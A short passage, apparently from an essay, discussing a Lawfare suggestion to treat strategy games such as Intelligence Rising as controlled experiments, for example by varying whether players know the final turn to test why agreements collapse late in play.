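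*Lawfare*'s remedy is to run games as controlled experiments. In Intelligence Rising, agreements often broke down in the closing minutes, and runners-up attacked when a rival was about to win. A useful experiment would vary whether players know which turn is the last. If randomly chosen groups that didn't know attacked much less often, the deadline would explain much of the pattern, and the facilitators' reports of it would be poor evidence about governments, which have no final turn. If they attacked just as often, the deadline would not explain the pattern, but players might still have attacked for reasons specific to a game, such as enjoying it or knowing that nobody would die.
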